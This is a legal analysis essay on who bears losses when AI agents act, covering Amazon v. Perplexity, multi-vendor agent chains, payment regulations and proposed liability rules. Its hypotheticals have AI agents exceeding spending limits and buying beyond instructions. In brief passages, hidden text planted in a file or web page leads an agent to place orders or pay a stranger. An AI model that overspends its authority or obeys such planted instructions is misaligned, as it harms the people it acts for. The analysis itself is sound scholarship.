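*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI agent that had its user's permission to be on a website but not the website owner's. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which includes an assistant that can shop for the user. When the user asks it to find something on Amazon, it works as follows:

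1. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers analyze the screenshots and send back instructions, such as where to go next.
3. The browser on the user's computer sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon recognize and block them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

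A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, an order that applies while a case continues. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes the court's finding that Comet entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". This fits how authority works between people. The restaurant owner can send Tom to the merchant's cellar to choose the wine, but the merchant doesn't have to let him in.

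The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court relied on the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. In the court's view, a program is not a "whoever", however advanced. Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The judges also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser.

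The court also took the tool view, but based it on a criminal statute rather than agency law. It didn't have to decide whether a user's permission can override a website's ban, because it concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

The decision was the first by a federal appeals court on agentic AI and the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges kept it narrow, writing that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The result might be different for an assistant that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, or for one that needed less direction. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

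Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Ropes & Gray gives the example of LinkedIn, which tried to stop hiQ, another company, from copying data from its site. The Ninth Circuit had sided with hiQ under the anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The companies ended the case by agreeing to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

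After the August ruling, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, as Constantin (2026) reported on September 21 in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how Comet's requests reach Amazon, the accusation could undermine the fact on which the August ruling depended. These rulings concerned an injunction, so they awarded no damages.

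A seller of valves could ban AI agents from its website in the same way. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent ordered there anyway, the August ruling suggests that the manufacturer itself visited the site. The manufacturer might then have broken the site's terms, but it would struggle to use its own breach as a reason not to pay for the valves.

### What a chain of AI agents would add

None of these cases involved one company's AI agent acting on the output of another company's AI agent. Venable, Frankfurt Kurnit and Ropes & Gray all reviewed the case law in 2026, and none cites such a decision. Frankfurt Kurnit describes chains of AI agents from different vendors as a problem that courts "will face". English law adds little so far. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from a group of London barristers, says that few cases on liability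 for AI harms have reached the courts.

The decisions do suggest that the manufacturer would lose if it argued that its purchasing agent had acted on its own. Courts have repeatedly attributed what software did to a person or company that used it. But the valve order contains facts that the earlier courts didn't have to consider:

| Case | What the software did | What is different about the valve order |
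|---|---|---|
| *Bockhorst* | Reinstated a policy after employees had learned of the accident | Nobody at the manufacturer knew about the mistake when the order went out |
| *Software Solutions Partners* | Issued policies of the kind insurers had programmed it to sell | The order exceeded a private limit |
| *Moffatt* | Gave a person wrong advice | Another program read the message and acted on it |
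| *Mobley* | Allegedly did hiring work that employers had handed to its vendor | The provider had no power to approve purchases |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Used a website that had banned it | The seller was willing to take orders from software |

*Bockhorst* comes closest to having an upstream error. Dame left the accident out when he forwarded the check, and the computer then acted on incomplete information, much as the purchasing agent acted on the word "approved". But the whole sequence took place inside State Farm's business, whereas the forecasting provider is a separate company. The court could therefore hold State Farm responsible without dividing the blame. It didn't have to decide whether Dame's knowledge alone counted as State Farm's, because more senior employees also knew.

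*Moffatt* could turn out differently if the customer also used an AI agent. Suppose Moffatt had asked a travel assistant to find the cheapest way to fly, and the assistant had read both the chatbot's reply and the linked page before booking. Rivers excused Moffatt from checking one part of the site against another, which is reasonable for a grieving person who has to travel the next day but harder to justify for a program that has both texts and can compare them almost instantly. The page was titled "Bereavement travel", so a careful human travel agent would have read it too, and Air Canada would have a much better argument that its customer had notice of the real rule.

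## Who pays in the end, and from whom can they recover?

When Tom orders the Burgundy without permission, the restaurant owner pays the merchant and then has a claim against Tom. Likewise, the manufacturer will usually owe the seller $200,000, because its order probably counts as its own act under the statutes on automated contracts. But it can't recover anything from the purchasing agent that exceeded the $50,000 limit, because the agent has no money. The manufacturer can pass on its $72,000 loss only if some company is legally responsible for it, and the forecasting provider is the obvious candidate.

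The seller's claim depends on what the seller could see, such as the order and the manufacturer's past conduct. A claim against the provider depends instead on what the provider promised the manufacturer and how carefully the two companies behaved.

### What the provider promised

The most direct claim is for breach of the subscription contract. Software providers often promise that a service will work substantially as its documentation describes, but they rarely promise that every output will be right. A service might have worked as described even if it forecast 5,000 valves for a factory that needed 500.

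The word "approved" could be more useful to the manufacturer. If the documentation defines it to mean that a forecast passed a quality check, and the provider never ran the check, the provider broke its promise. If the forecast did pass the check, the word was accurate in the provider's sense.

The manufacturer can recover only losses that the provider could have foreseen when the two made the contract. A company that sells forecasts to factories can foresee that a forecast ten times too high will leave a customer with surplus parts, but it might not foresee that the customer's spending limit wouldn't work. If the ordering software had enforced the limit, the manufacturer would have lost only $12,000, so the provider can plausibly argue that the other $60,000 came from the manufacturer's own system.

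Even if the manufacturer wins completely, it may recover little, because software contracts commonly limit the provider's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the manufacturer pays $10,000 a year under such a contract, it would recover $10,000 and bear the remaining $62,000. With an even chance of winning, the claim is worth $5,000 before legal fees, which could easily exceed that amount. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, and a provider would probably classify a loss on reselling another company's valves as indirect.

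Courts don't enforce every clause of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court refuses to apply them. This argument is more likely to help a consumer than a manufacturer, because courts expect businesses to read and negotiate their contracts. New York courts also refuse to apply liability caps to gross negligence. One bad forecast wouldn't count as gross negligence, but the manufacturer would have a better case if the provider had known for months that its agent was adding "approved" to forecasts that nobody had checked.

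Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that providers resist liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use their AI agents, and so can't measure the risk. The same forecasting error might cost a small workshop $700 and a carmaker $7 million, although both pay the same subscription. But a liability cap equal to a year's fees gives the provider little financial reason to prevent errors that cost its customers far more. Gabison and Xian think contracts are the best place to divide these risks, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract.

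### Careless statements and defective products

The manufacturer could also sue for negligent misrepresentation, the ground on which Moffatt won against Air Canada. In the usual American version, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their own transactions is liable to those who justifiably rely on it. A forecasting service fits this description well because it sells information.

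The manufacturer relied on the provider's message for both its own budget and the number of valves the factory would need, but it seems to have had good reason to trust the provider only about the number of valves. A court might therefore compensate the manufacturer only for the 1,250 valves it could have bought within its budget, which again comes to $12,000.

Tort law covers wrongs other than breach of contract, but many states don't allow one party to a contract to sue the other in tort for a purely financial loss. Some make an exception for businesses that supply information. Liability caps also usually cover tort claims between the parties, so the manufacturer might still recover no more than $10,000.

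Product liability makes suppliers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof that anyone was careless. Gabison and Xian explain that an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain, but that it is uncertain when these rules apply to software, because software is partly a product and partly a service. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has used product liability against OpenAI.

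Product liability doesn't fit the valve order because it normally covers injuries and damage to property, and here the manufacturer just has too many working valves. Suppose instead that the provider's agent had recommended valves rated for too low a pressure, and one burst and injured a worker. She would have a much better claim against the provider, and the $10,000 cap wouldn't apply because she never agreed to it.

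### Who warrants a program's authority?

An outsider who can't enforce a contract against the principal may be able to recover from whoever claimed to act for the principal. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who purports to make a contract for a principal they have no power to bind gives the outsider an implied warranty of authority. The outsider can sue for breach of that warranty and claim the profit it expected from the contract. The outsider has no claim if the principal ratifies the contract, if the person gave notice that they were not warranting their authority, or if the outsider knew that the person had no actual authority.

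Honesty and care are no defense. In the 1910 English case *Yonge v Toynbee*, a firm of solicitors defended a client without knowing that he had become insane. His insanity had ended their authority, so they had to pay the other side's costs.

The rule has a gap when the order comes from the deployer's own software. Suppose a court takes the agency view and decides that the purchasing agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. The program can't give a warranty because it is not a person, and the engineer who installed it never claimed to be making a contract with the seller. Only the manufacturer is left, and it makes little sense for a company to warrant its own authority to bind itself.

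A court could fill the gap by treating the deployer as warranting its software's authority. The manufacturer would then owe the seller the lost profit on an order that supposedly didn't bind it. The tool view leads to nearly the same result directly, which is another reason to prefer it for a deployer's own system.

The warranty works normally when the software belongs to another company. Suppose the manufacturer asked for 5,000 valves, but the sourcing firm's AI agent orders 8,000 in the manufacturer's name. The firm is a legal person, and under the tool view the order is its own act. If the seller has never heard from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer refuses the extra 3,000 valves, the firm has breached its warranty. If the seller would have made a profit of $10 on each valve, the firm owes it $30,000, however thoroughly the firm tested its software.

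The firm could avoid this by stating in each order that it doesn't warrant its authority, but a sensible seller would then ask the manufacturer to confirm. If the manufacturer has to accept all 8,000 because of apparent authority, it can claim against the firm for disobeying its instructions, as the restaurant owner can against Tom.

The forecasting provider gives no such warranty in the original valve order. It sent the manufacturer a message and made no contract with anybody in the manufacturer's name.

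### When the outsider sues in tort

An outsider may have a claim even when there is no deal to enforce. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the seller that an order for 5,000 valves is certain and asks it to turn away another customer. The seller does so, and no order follows. The seller has no contract with the manufacturer, but it might sue for misrepresentation and claim what it lost by relying on the statement.

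Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a tort that an agent commits while dealing or communicating with an outsider, if actions within the agent's apparent authority constituted the tort or helped to conceal it. Suppose the owner lets customers store wine in the cellar and puts Tom in charge of it. Tom accepts a customer's wine, worth $4,000, then sells it and keeps the money. Under the ordinary rule for employees' torts, the owner might argue that Tom was acting only for himself. That argument fails under section 7.08 because she made Tom appear authorized to accept the wine.

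Section 7.08 is harder to apply to software than apparent authority is in contract cases, partly because it refers only to an agent, whereas section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor". A court would also have to find that the program had committed a tort. Fraud, for example, requires knowledge that a statement is false, and it is doubtful that a program can know this in the legal sense.

Under the tool view, the seller would have to show that the manufacturer itself was careless, for example by choosing a purchasing agent with a record of inventing facts or by failing to check what the agent was telling suppliers. Gabison and Xian compare these failures to negligent hiring and negligent supervision. They treat a deployer's choice of its first AI agent as hiring, but think supervision is the better fit if that agent selects others to do parts of the work. A manufacturer whose purchasing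 agent found the forecasting service on its own could therefore be asked why it let the agent choose sources of information unsupervised.

As PYMNTS notes, California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming harm on the AI systems they build or use. If the seller sued in California, the manufacturer couldn't defend itself by saying its purchasing agent had acted autonomously, and the provider couldn't use that defense for its forecasting agent.

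The law doesn't make either company liable, though. The seller would still have to prove every part of its claim, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company was at fault. So the manufacturer could blame the provider's forecast, and the provider could blame the manufacturer's lack of a cap. AB 316 matters less in a contract dispute, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already lets programs make contracts that nobody reviewed.

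A contract between the manufacturer and the provider can't settle what either owes to others. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". The seller never agreed to the $10,000 cap, so the cap wouldn't limit a claim by the seller against the provider. But that claim would probably fail, because the seller never saw the forecast and so didn't rely on it.

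### Three providers and one wrong number

Suppose the manufacturer uses three outside services. The first provider's inventory agent reports a shortage of "500". The second provider's forecasting agent treats the figure as boxes of ten and converts it to 5,000 valves. The third provider's coordinating agent sends that number to the purchasing agent with the word "approved".

To recover from any of them, the manufacturer has to show that the company broke a promise or was careless, and that this probably caused the loss. The inventory provider can point to documentation that specifies single valves, and the forecasting provider to documentation that specifies boxes. The coordinating provider passed on the number it received, though it would have to explain the word "approved". If both sets of documentation are accurate, the mistake was in connecting the two services, and the manufacturer's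 own developers may have made it.

FBT Gibbons, a law firm, argues that disputes about AI agents' purchases will often depend on who can produce the right records. It lists five kinds of evidence:

- what the user told the agent to do
- which permissions and limits applied when the agent acted
- what the agent did and why it chose that option
- which terms the merchant presented, and to whom
- how the payment was authorized

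These would be enough for many disputes over one shopping assistant. A dispute over the valve order also requires a record of what each upstream agent sent, including the units and what the status labels meant. The manufacturer can save the messages it receives, but the reasons for a wrong forecast may exist only in the provider's logs. If the provider deletes them after 30 days and the manufacturer finds the surplus on day 40, the evidence is gone. A subscription contract that requires the provider to keep its logs could therefore be worth more than a slightly higher cap.

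FBT Gibbons particularly emphasizes an agent's reasons for its choices. Those reasons may be the least reliable part of the record, because an explanation a language model writes afterward may not match what produced its output. A saved copy of the model's exact inputs would be better evidence, and someone could rerun them to see whether the error recurs.

Courts sometimes help a claimant who can't identify which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. This rule would help the manufacturer only if it could show that every provider had been careless. It doesn't apply when just one provider was at fault, or when each acted reasonably but their systems were incompatible.

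Each of the three providers also has its own contract. With a $10,000 cap in each, the manufacturer could recover at most $30,000, and it would have to prove a separate claim against each company.

### A bank receives a payment order

Payment law shows how legislators can allocate losses between parties whose computers exchange messages. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers most wire transfers between businesses. Suppose the purchasing agent also pays for the valves, by telling the manufacturer's bank to send the seller $200,000. If the manufacturer objects, the rules work in this order:

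1. A payment order is the customer's if the customer authorized it or "is otherwise bound by it under the law of agency", in the words of the Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*. Apparent authority can therefore be enough.
2. If the order wasn't authorized in this sense, it can still count as the customer's when the two had agreed on a security procedure. The procedure must be commercially reasonable. The bank must prove that it followed the procedure in good faith, and that it obeyed any written limits the customer had set on which orders to accept.
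3. The customer can still get its money back by proving that the order didn't come, directly or indirectly, from certain people. Under the Arizona Legislature's *47-4A203. Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, they include anyone the customer had entrusted with payments or with the security procedure. They also include anyone who got into the customer's payment systems or obtained security information from a source the customer controlled. The New York version, on Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, makes clear that this applies even if the customer wasn't at fault.

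The official comment to Article 4A explains that agency rules are little help to a bank that sees only a message on a screen, because the bank can't tell who sent it or what authority they had. Article 4A therefore lets the bank rely on a test of the message. The bank doesn't need to believe anything about the purchasing agent, so it avoids the difficulty a seller faces when relying on apparent authority.

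If the manufacturer gave the purchasing agent the codes for the security procedure, the bank can almost certainly charge the account. The result changes if the manufacturer told the bank in writing to reject orders above $50,000, or if the procedure required a phone call for large payments and the bank skipped the call.

A planted message is a harder case. A stranger might hide text in a file that leads the purchasing agent to use its real codes to send the stranger $200,000. The manufacturer could argue that the stranger never entered its payment systems. The bank would reply that the stranger gained access through the agent, or that the staff who run the agent indirectly caused the order. The manufacturer would probably lose because it has the burden of proof.

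These rules determine only whether the bank can charge the account. A manufacturer that loses against its bank can still argue with the seller about whether it owed the money.

### A shopper's agent overspends

A different federal rule, Regulation E, protects consumers when money is transferred electronically from their accounts. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what they can lose. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is lost or stolen can lose at most $50. After that, the limit is normally $500. If a consumer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it, they can be liable for the full amount of later transfers that a report would have prevented.

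For example, a woman learns on Monday that someone has stolen her debit card. The thief takes $40 by the end of Wednesday and $2,360 on Friday. If she calls the bank on Wednesday night, she loses $40. If she waits until the next Monday, she loses $500, provided the bank can show that an earlier call would have stopped Friday's transfer.

Now suppose she gives the card details to an AI agent and asks for the best laptop under $500, but the agent buys one for $2,400. Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. She has a $2,400 laptop, so the bank can argue that she benefited.

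The regulation also has an exception for when the consumer has given someone an access device, such as a card or a PIN. If that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. The comment's examples are a family member and a co-worker.

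She might reply that a program isn't a person, but she would still pay the full $2,400. The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organization, according to Lexaris, a website that reproduces legislation. An unauthorized transfer must be initiated by a person other than the consumer, so if the program isn't a person, the payment it initiated isn't an unauthorized transfer. If a court instead looks at the company that runs the AI agent, the exception applies because that company is an organization to which she gave her card details.

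The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats the question as unsettled, and so does FBT Gibbons. The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized, but the wording favors the bank when an agent overspends.

Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that this cap doesn't apply if the user of the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Someone who stores a card with a shopping agent and lets it buy things has probably given the agent at least apparent authority, and the card company can't see a private $500 limit on the agent's spending.

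The table shows how the debit card rules would probably treat a payment of $2,400:

| What happened | The consumer's likely loss |
|---|---|
| A thief stole the card | At most $50 or $500 if she reports it in time |
| A hacker stole the card details from the AI agent's provider | Normally the same as for a thief |
| A relative she gave the card to overspent | $2,400 |
| Her AI agent overspent | Probably $2,400 |
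| Hidden text on a web page made her AI agent pay a stranger | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the stranger never had the card details. The CFPB's comment protects consumers when someone obtains the access device through fraud. Here, the agent had the details with her permission, and the fraud was in what it read. It helps her that she received no benefit, but a bank could still argue that the payment came from the agent she had chosen.

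### The banks' new terms

In the fall of 2026, large American banks tried to avoid responsibility for payments that AI agents authorize. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that both banks had joined JPMorgan Chase in limiting what AI agents can do with customers' accounts. Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for such payments.

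Some banks then changed their terms. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes Citibank's new terms from November. If a customer gives an outside company's AI agent access to an account, Citibank treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in effect since November 24, lets the bank treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

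These terms probably change little when an agent overspends, because the exception in Regulation E already puts the loss on the customer. A hacked agent is different, because CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a transfer is unauthorized when a hacker steals a consumer's account details from another company and uses them. The consumer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability, and a contract can't waive her rights under the federal law. Citibank would probably be breaking that law if it used its terms to refuse a refund for such a transfer.

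Businesses don't have this protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) also governs its online service for businesses. The manufacturer would have to rely on Article 4A, which limits how far a bank can change the rules on wire transfers by contract.

The banks' complaint is reasonable because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out. At the conference it describes, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers control the software, but today a consumer would struggle to make one pay. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers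 would sue over small losses, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms.

OpenAI has avoided much of the problem for now because its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, requires the user to approve every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). A user who approves a $2,400 laptop has given actual authority for that purchase. Wagman expects companies to drop the approval step, because an agent that has to ask each time only makes checkout faster.

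She also describes a failure that payment law barely covers. A user gives an agent a $5,000 vacation budget, and it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The agent stayed within its budget and the airline supplied what the agent ordered, so the user can't claim that the payment was unauthorized or that the goods were missing. The manufacturer would be in the same position if its agent had spent exactly $50,000 on valves the company didn't need.

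### Where the $72,000 ends up

The table below applies these rules to the four patterns, assuming a $10,000 cap in every provider's contract and leaving out legal fees and freight. Two of the patterns need different facts to produce a loss of $72,000.

When the agents belong to two trading parties, the error is on the seller's side. The seller's agent sells 18,000 valves to a large buyer at $36 each, although the seller had privately told it to accept no less than $40 and could have sold them all at that price.

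If an outsider forges an order, the manufacturer refuses the valves when they arrive at its warehouse. The seller takes all 5,000 back, then sells 500 at $40 and the rest at $24.

| Pattern | Who bears the loss first, and why | Possible recovery | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The manufacturer runs both agents | The manufacturer, because the order is its own act | Up to $10,000 from the company that supplied the model, if it broke a promise | The seller had reason to know the quantity was a mistake, and the manufacturer objected promptly |
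| 2. The agents belong to the buyer and the seller | The seller, because its system made the offer | Up to $10,000 from the provider of its sales agent, if the provider broke a promise | The buyer knew about the $40 minimum |
| 3. An outside provider's agent advises the purchasing agent | The manufacturer, because the order is its own act | Up to $10,000 from the forecasting provider, for breach of contract or a careless statement | The seller knew about the $50,000 limit, and the manufacturer objected promptly |
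| 4a. A stranger forges the order | The seller, because the manufacturer made no manifestation | The full $72,000 from the stranger, if anyone can find them and they can pay | The manufacturer carelessly exposed its ordering key, or used the valves after learning of the forgery |
| 4b. A stranger plants "approved" in a file | The manufacturer, because its own system sent the order | The full $72,000 from the stranger, or up to $10,000 from a provider that had promised to screen the file | The seller had reason to suspect the order, and the manufacturer objected promptly |

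## Which rule for chains of AI agents do scholars propose?

In a May 2026 discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, Singapore's technology regulator (IMDA, 2026) asked who bears the loss if an agent departs from its instructions despite its safeguards. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026). Other writers have proposed rules that would put the $72,000 loss from the valve order on the manufacturer, the seller or a software developer. Comparing these rules requires some idea of what a good rule would achieve.

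### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

Rasmusen argues that agency law tends to place the loss from an agent's mistake on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. He assumes that the agent can't pay, which is also true of software. In his model, the principal spends an amount *p* on care and the third party spends *t*. Their care lowers the probability of a mistake, *f*(*p*, *t*), and each mistake costs *X*. Leaving aside the cost of using the agent, a good rule makes this total as small as possible:

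*p* + *t* + *f*(*p*, *t*) × *X*

Suppose a large valve order has a 2% chance of going wrong and costing $72,000, an expected loss of $1,440. Any of three companies could prevent the mistake. The manufacturer could pay someone $200 to compare the order with its budget and the factory's needs. The seller could spend $500 to hold the order and call the purchasing director. The forecasting agent's provider could spend $2,000 testing how customers' software reacts to the agent's messages.

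| Precaution | Cost | Net saving on one order | Cost per order over 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer checks the order | $200 | $1,240 | $200 |
| The seller calls to confirm | $500 | $940 | $500 |
| The provider tests its agent | $2,000 | −$560 | $20 |

For a single order, the manufacturer should bear the loss, because it would then spend $200 to avoid losing $1,440. If the seller bore the loss, it would make the call, and the same protection would cost $300 more. If the provider bore the loss, nobody would take any precaution, since paying for an occasional loss is cheaper than the test.

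The answer changes when one precaution protects many orders. The manufacturer and the seller have to repeat their checks for each order, but the provider can test once for all its customers. Over 100 similar orders, a $2,000 test would prevent $144,000 in expected losses. The test costs less than the manufacturer's checks once it covers more than ten orders.

Rasmusen uses the same reasoning to put most losses on principals, who can often spread the cost of testing an agent over many transactions. His model has no counterpart to a commercial AI agent's provider, which may have the most transactions. His argument could therefore favor making the provider pay, though he developed it to explain why principals do.

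The manufacturer can automate its precautions too. It can pay a programmer $200 once to cap every order at $50,000. The cap would protect all future orders whatever caused the error, including text that a stranger planted, while the provider's test covers only the provider's own messages. But the manufacturer would still lose $12,000 on a mistaken order at the limit, so the cap removes only $1,200 of the $1,440 expected loss on each order. The remaining $240 is more than the $20 the provider's test would cost, so both precautions are worth having.

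Splitting the loss doesn't reliably lead to the right precautions. Suppose the only available check costs $1,000 and would prevent an expected loss of $1,440. The check is worth buying, but if the manufacturer and the seller shared the loss equally, each would save only $720 by paying for it, so neither would. Drawing on the economist Bengt Holmström's work on teams, Rasmusen concludes that sharing works only if the rule also considers how careful each party was, or punishes both so heavily that each faces the full loss. Negligence law already considers how careful each party was.

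The third party is sometimes the one that can most easily prevent an agent's mistake, because it is present when the agent makes the deal. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a buyer's agent offers $700 for a refrigerator listed at $400, just to get it slightly sooner. The seller knows that the buyer wouldn't value speed that highly, so the buyer isn't bound. At $450 the buyer would probably be bound, because the seller couldn't easily tell that anything was wrong.

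He finds the same pattern in two cases about one auction company that sold diamond rings without their owners' permission. In 1950, a lender lost his claim to a ring because he had known that the company had bounced a check and was struggling to repay him. Three years later, an ordinary customer who had no reason to be suspicious kept her ring.

Companies can often replace a bad legal rule with a contract, but Rasmusen points out that this is difficult when the agent whose errors are the problem also negotiates the contract. A purchasing agent that ignores its spending limit is a poor choice to negotiate who pays when it overspends. People at the two companies could sign an agreement in advance, unless their AI agents first find each other while placing the order.

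### Five possible rules

The table applies five rules to the valve order and to the version in which a stranger plants "approved: order 5,000 valves" in a file that the purchasing agent reads. It assumes that the seller doesn't know about the private $50,000 limit.

| Rule | Who bears the valve loss | If a stranger planted the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Every output binds the deployer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
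| Apparent authority applies to software by analogy | The manufacturer, if something it said or did made the seller's reliance reasonable; otherwise the seller | The same |
| The law presumes that the developer of the orchestrating agent is responsible | The purchasing agent's developer, after the manufacturer has paid the seller | The same, unless the developer can show that someone else was to blame |
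| Large orders require a credential | The seller, if it accepted the order without a credential for $200,000 | The same |
| Software checks authority before each act | Nobody, if the check stops the order; the manufacturer, if one of its staff approves it | The same |

### Rules that look to the deployer

The simplest rule binds the deployer to every output. It has the advantage Kerr saw in making users bear the risk of their programs. Some state legislators want a similar rule for chatbots. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm* describes bills that would make companies liable for financial losses when their customer service bots give materially misleading information.

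Strict binding rewards careless sellers. A seller that received an order for 50,000 valves could ship them without asking whether the order was a mistake, then demand full payment. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the defense of mistake for errors that the seller had reason to notice. That seems right, although it brings back some of the arguments about reasonableness that a strict rule was supposed to remove.

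Strict binding is also harder to justify for consumers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can configure a shopping agent to favor retailers that share revenue with it, using instructions the shopper never sees. The manufacturer can cap its own purchasing agent for $200, but a shopper has no comparable way to find or remove a hidden preference.

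Applying apparent authority by analogy would let courts consider both sides' conduct. Riedl and Desai explain that a principal is responsible for managing how much authority its agent appears to have, which shifts the risk that the agent acts improperly from the third party to the principal. They also warn that if third parties couldn't trust deals made through agents, a principal could second-guess its agent's decision and reject even an authorized contract.

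This rule fits Rasmusen's criterion well, but it is expensive to apply. A court might need evidence about the manufacturer's past orders, the seller's software and what a sensible clerk would have done. If each side spent $40,000 on lawyers and experts, together they would spend more than the $72,000 in dispute. Regular trading partners can avoid much of this expense by agreeing on a limit, for example that any order above 1,000 valves needs the purchasing director's confirmation, but strangers would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

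The analogy also has a gap when an AI agent doesn't name the company behind it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that when a third party knows a human agent represents someone but doesn't know whom, the agent ordinarily becomes a party to the contract along with the principal. The reason is that the third party can't judge whether an unknown principal will be able to pay. A program can't become a party, so the third party would lose this extra debtor. A court could make the company running the program a party instead, provided the third party can find out which company it is.

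Courts could also look to the factors that Gervais and Nay propose for treating a system's conduct as intentional. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, list five:

- how far it went beyond what a human had directed
- how persistently it pursued a goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how difficult its behavior is to explain
- where its deployer used it, including any high-risk setting or vulnerable users

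The purchasing agent exceeded its instructions by $150,000, so the first factor would carry some weight. But a court could not determine from the factors whether to attribute the mistake to the manufacturer, the forecasting provider or both.

### Rules that look to a developer

Anita Srinivasan, writing in June 2026, argues that existing legal frameworks assume a single AI agent whose developer is easy to identify. Product liability law, for example, has rules for manufacturers that build products from other companies' components, but it assumes that someone chose the components in advance. An orchestrating agent, which divides a task among other agents, may choose them while it is running. Srinivasan proposes three changes:

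1. Regulators would require a log of every handoff, showing the agent involved, its instructions, its output and its developer.
2. Each agent would have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer.
3. Legislators would specify how to divide liability when agents from different developers combine without a human authorizing the combination.

Srinivasan offers three options for dividing liability but doesn't choose among them. Under joint and several liability, the injured party could recover the whole loss from any responsible company. Under proportional fault, each company would pay in proportion to its fault. The third option is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise.

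The presumption would help most in a chain like the one with three providers, where the manufacturer can't tell whether the inventory agent, the forecasting agent or the coordinating agent caused the error. The coordinating agent's developer would have to explain what happened. In the simpler valve order, the purchasing agent is arguably the orchestrator because it consulted the forecasting service. If the manufacturer's own staff built the purchasing agent, the manufacturer would still bear the loss. If an outside vendor built it, the vendor would be liable, but its contract might still cap the claim at $10,000 unless the new statute overrode the cap.

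A developer could fairly object that it didn't choose the components. But it could restrict its agent to services that keep logs and accept liability for their errors, and one such restriction would protect every customer. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible when its agent finds a bad forecasting service by itself. The reason is much weaker when the customer chose the service, as the manufacturer did when it subscribed to the provider's forecasts. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption by proving that the customer made the choice.

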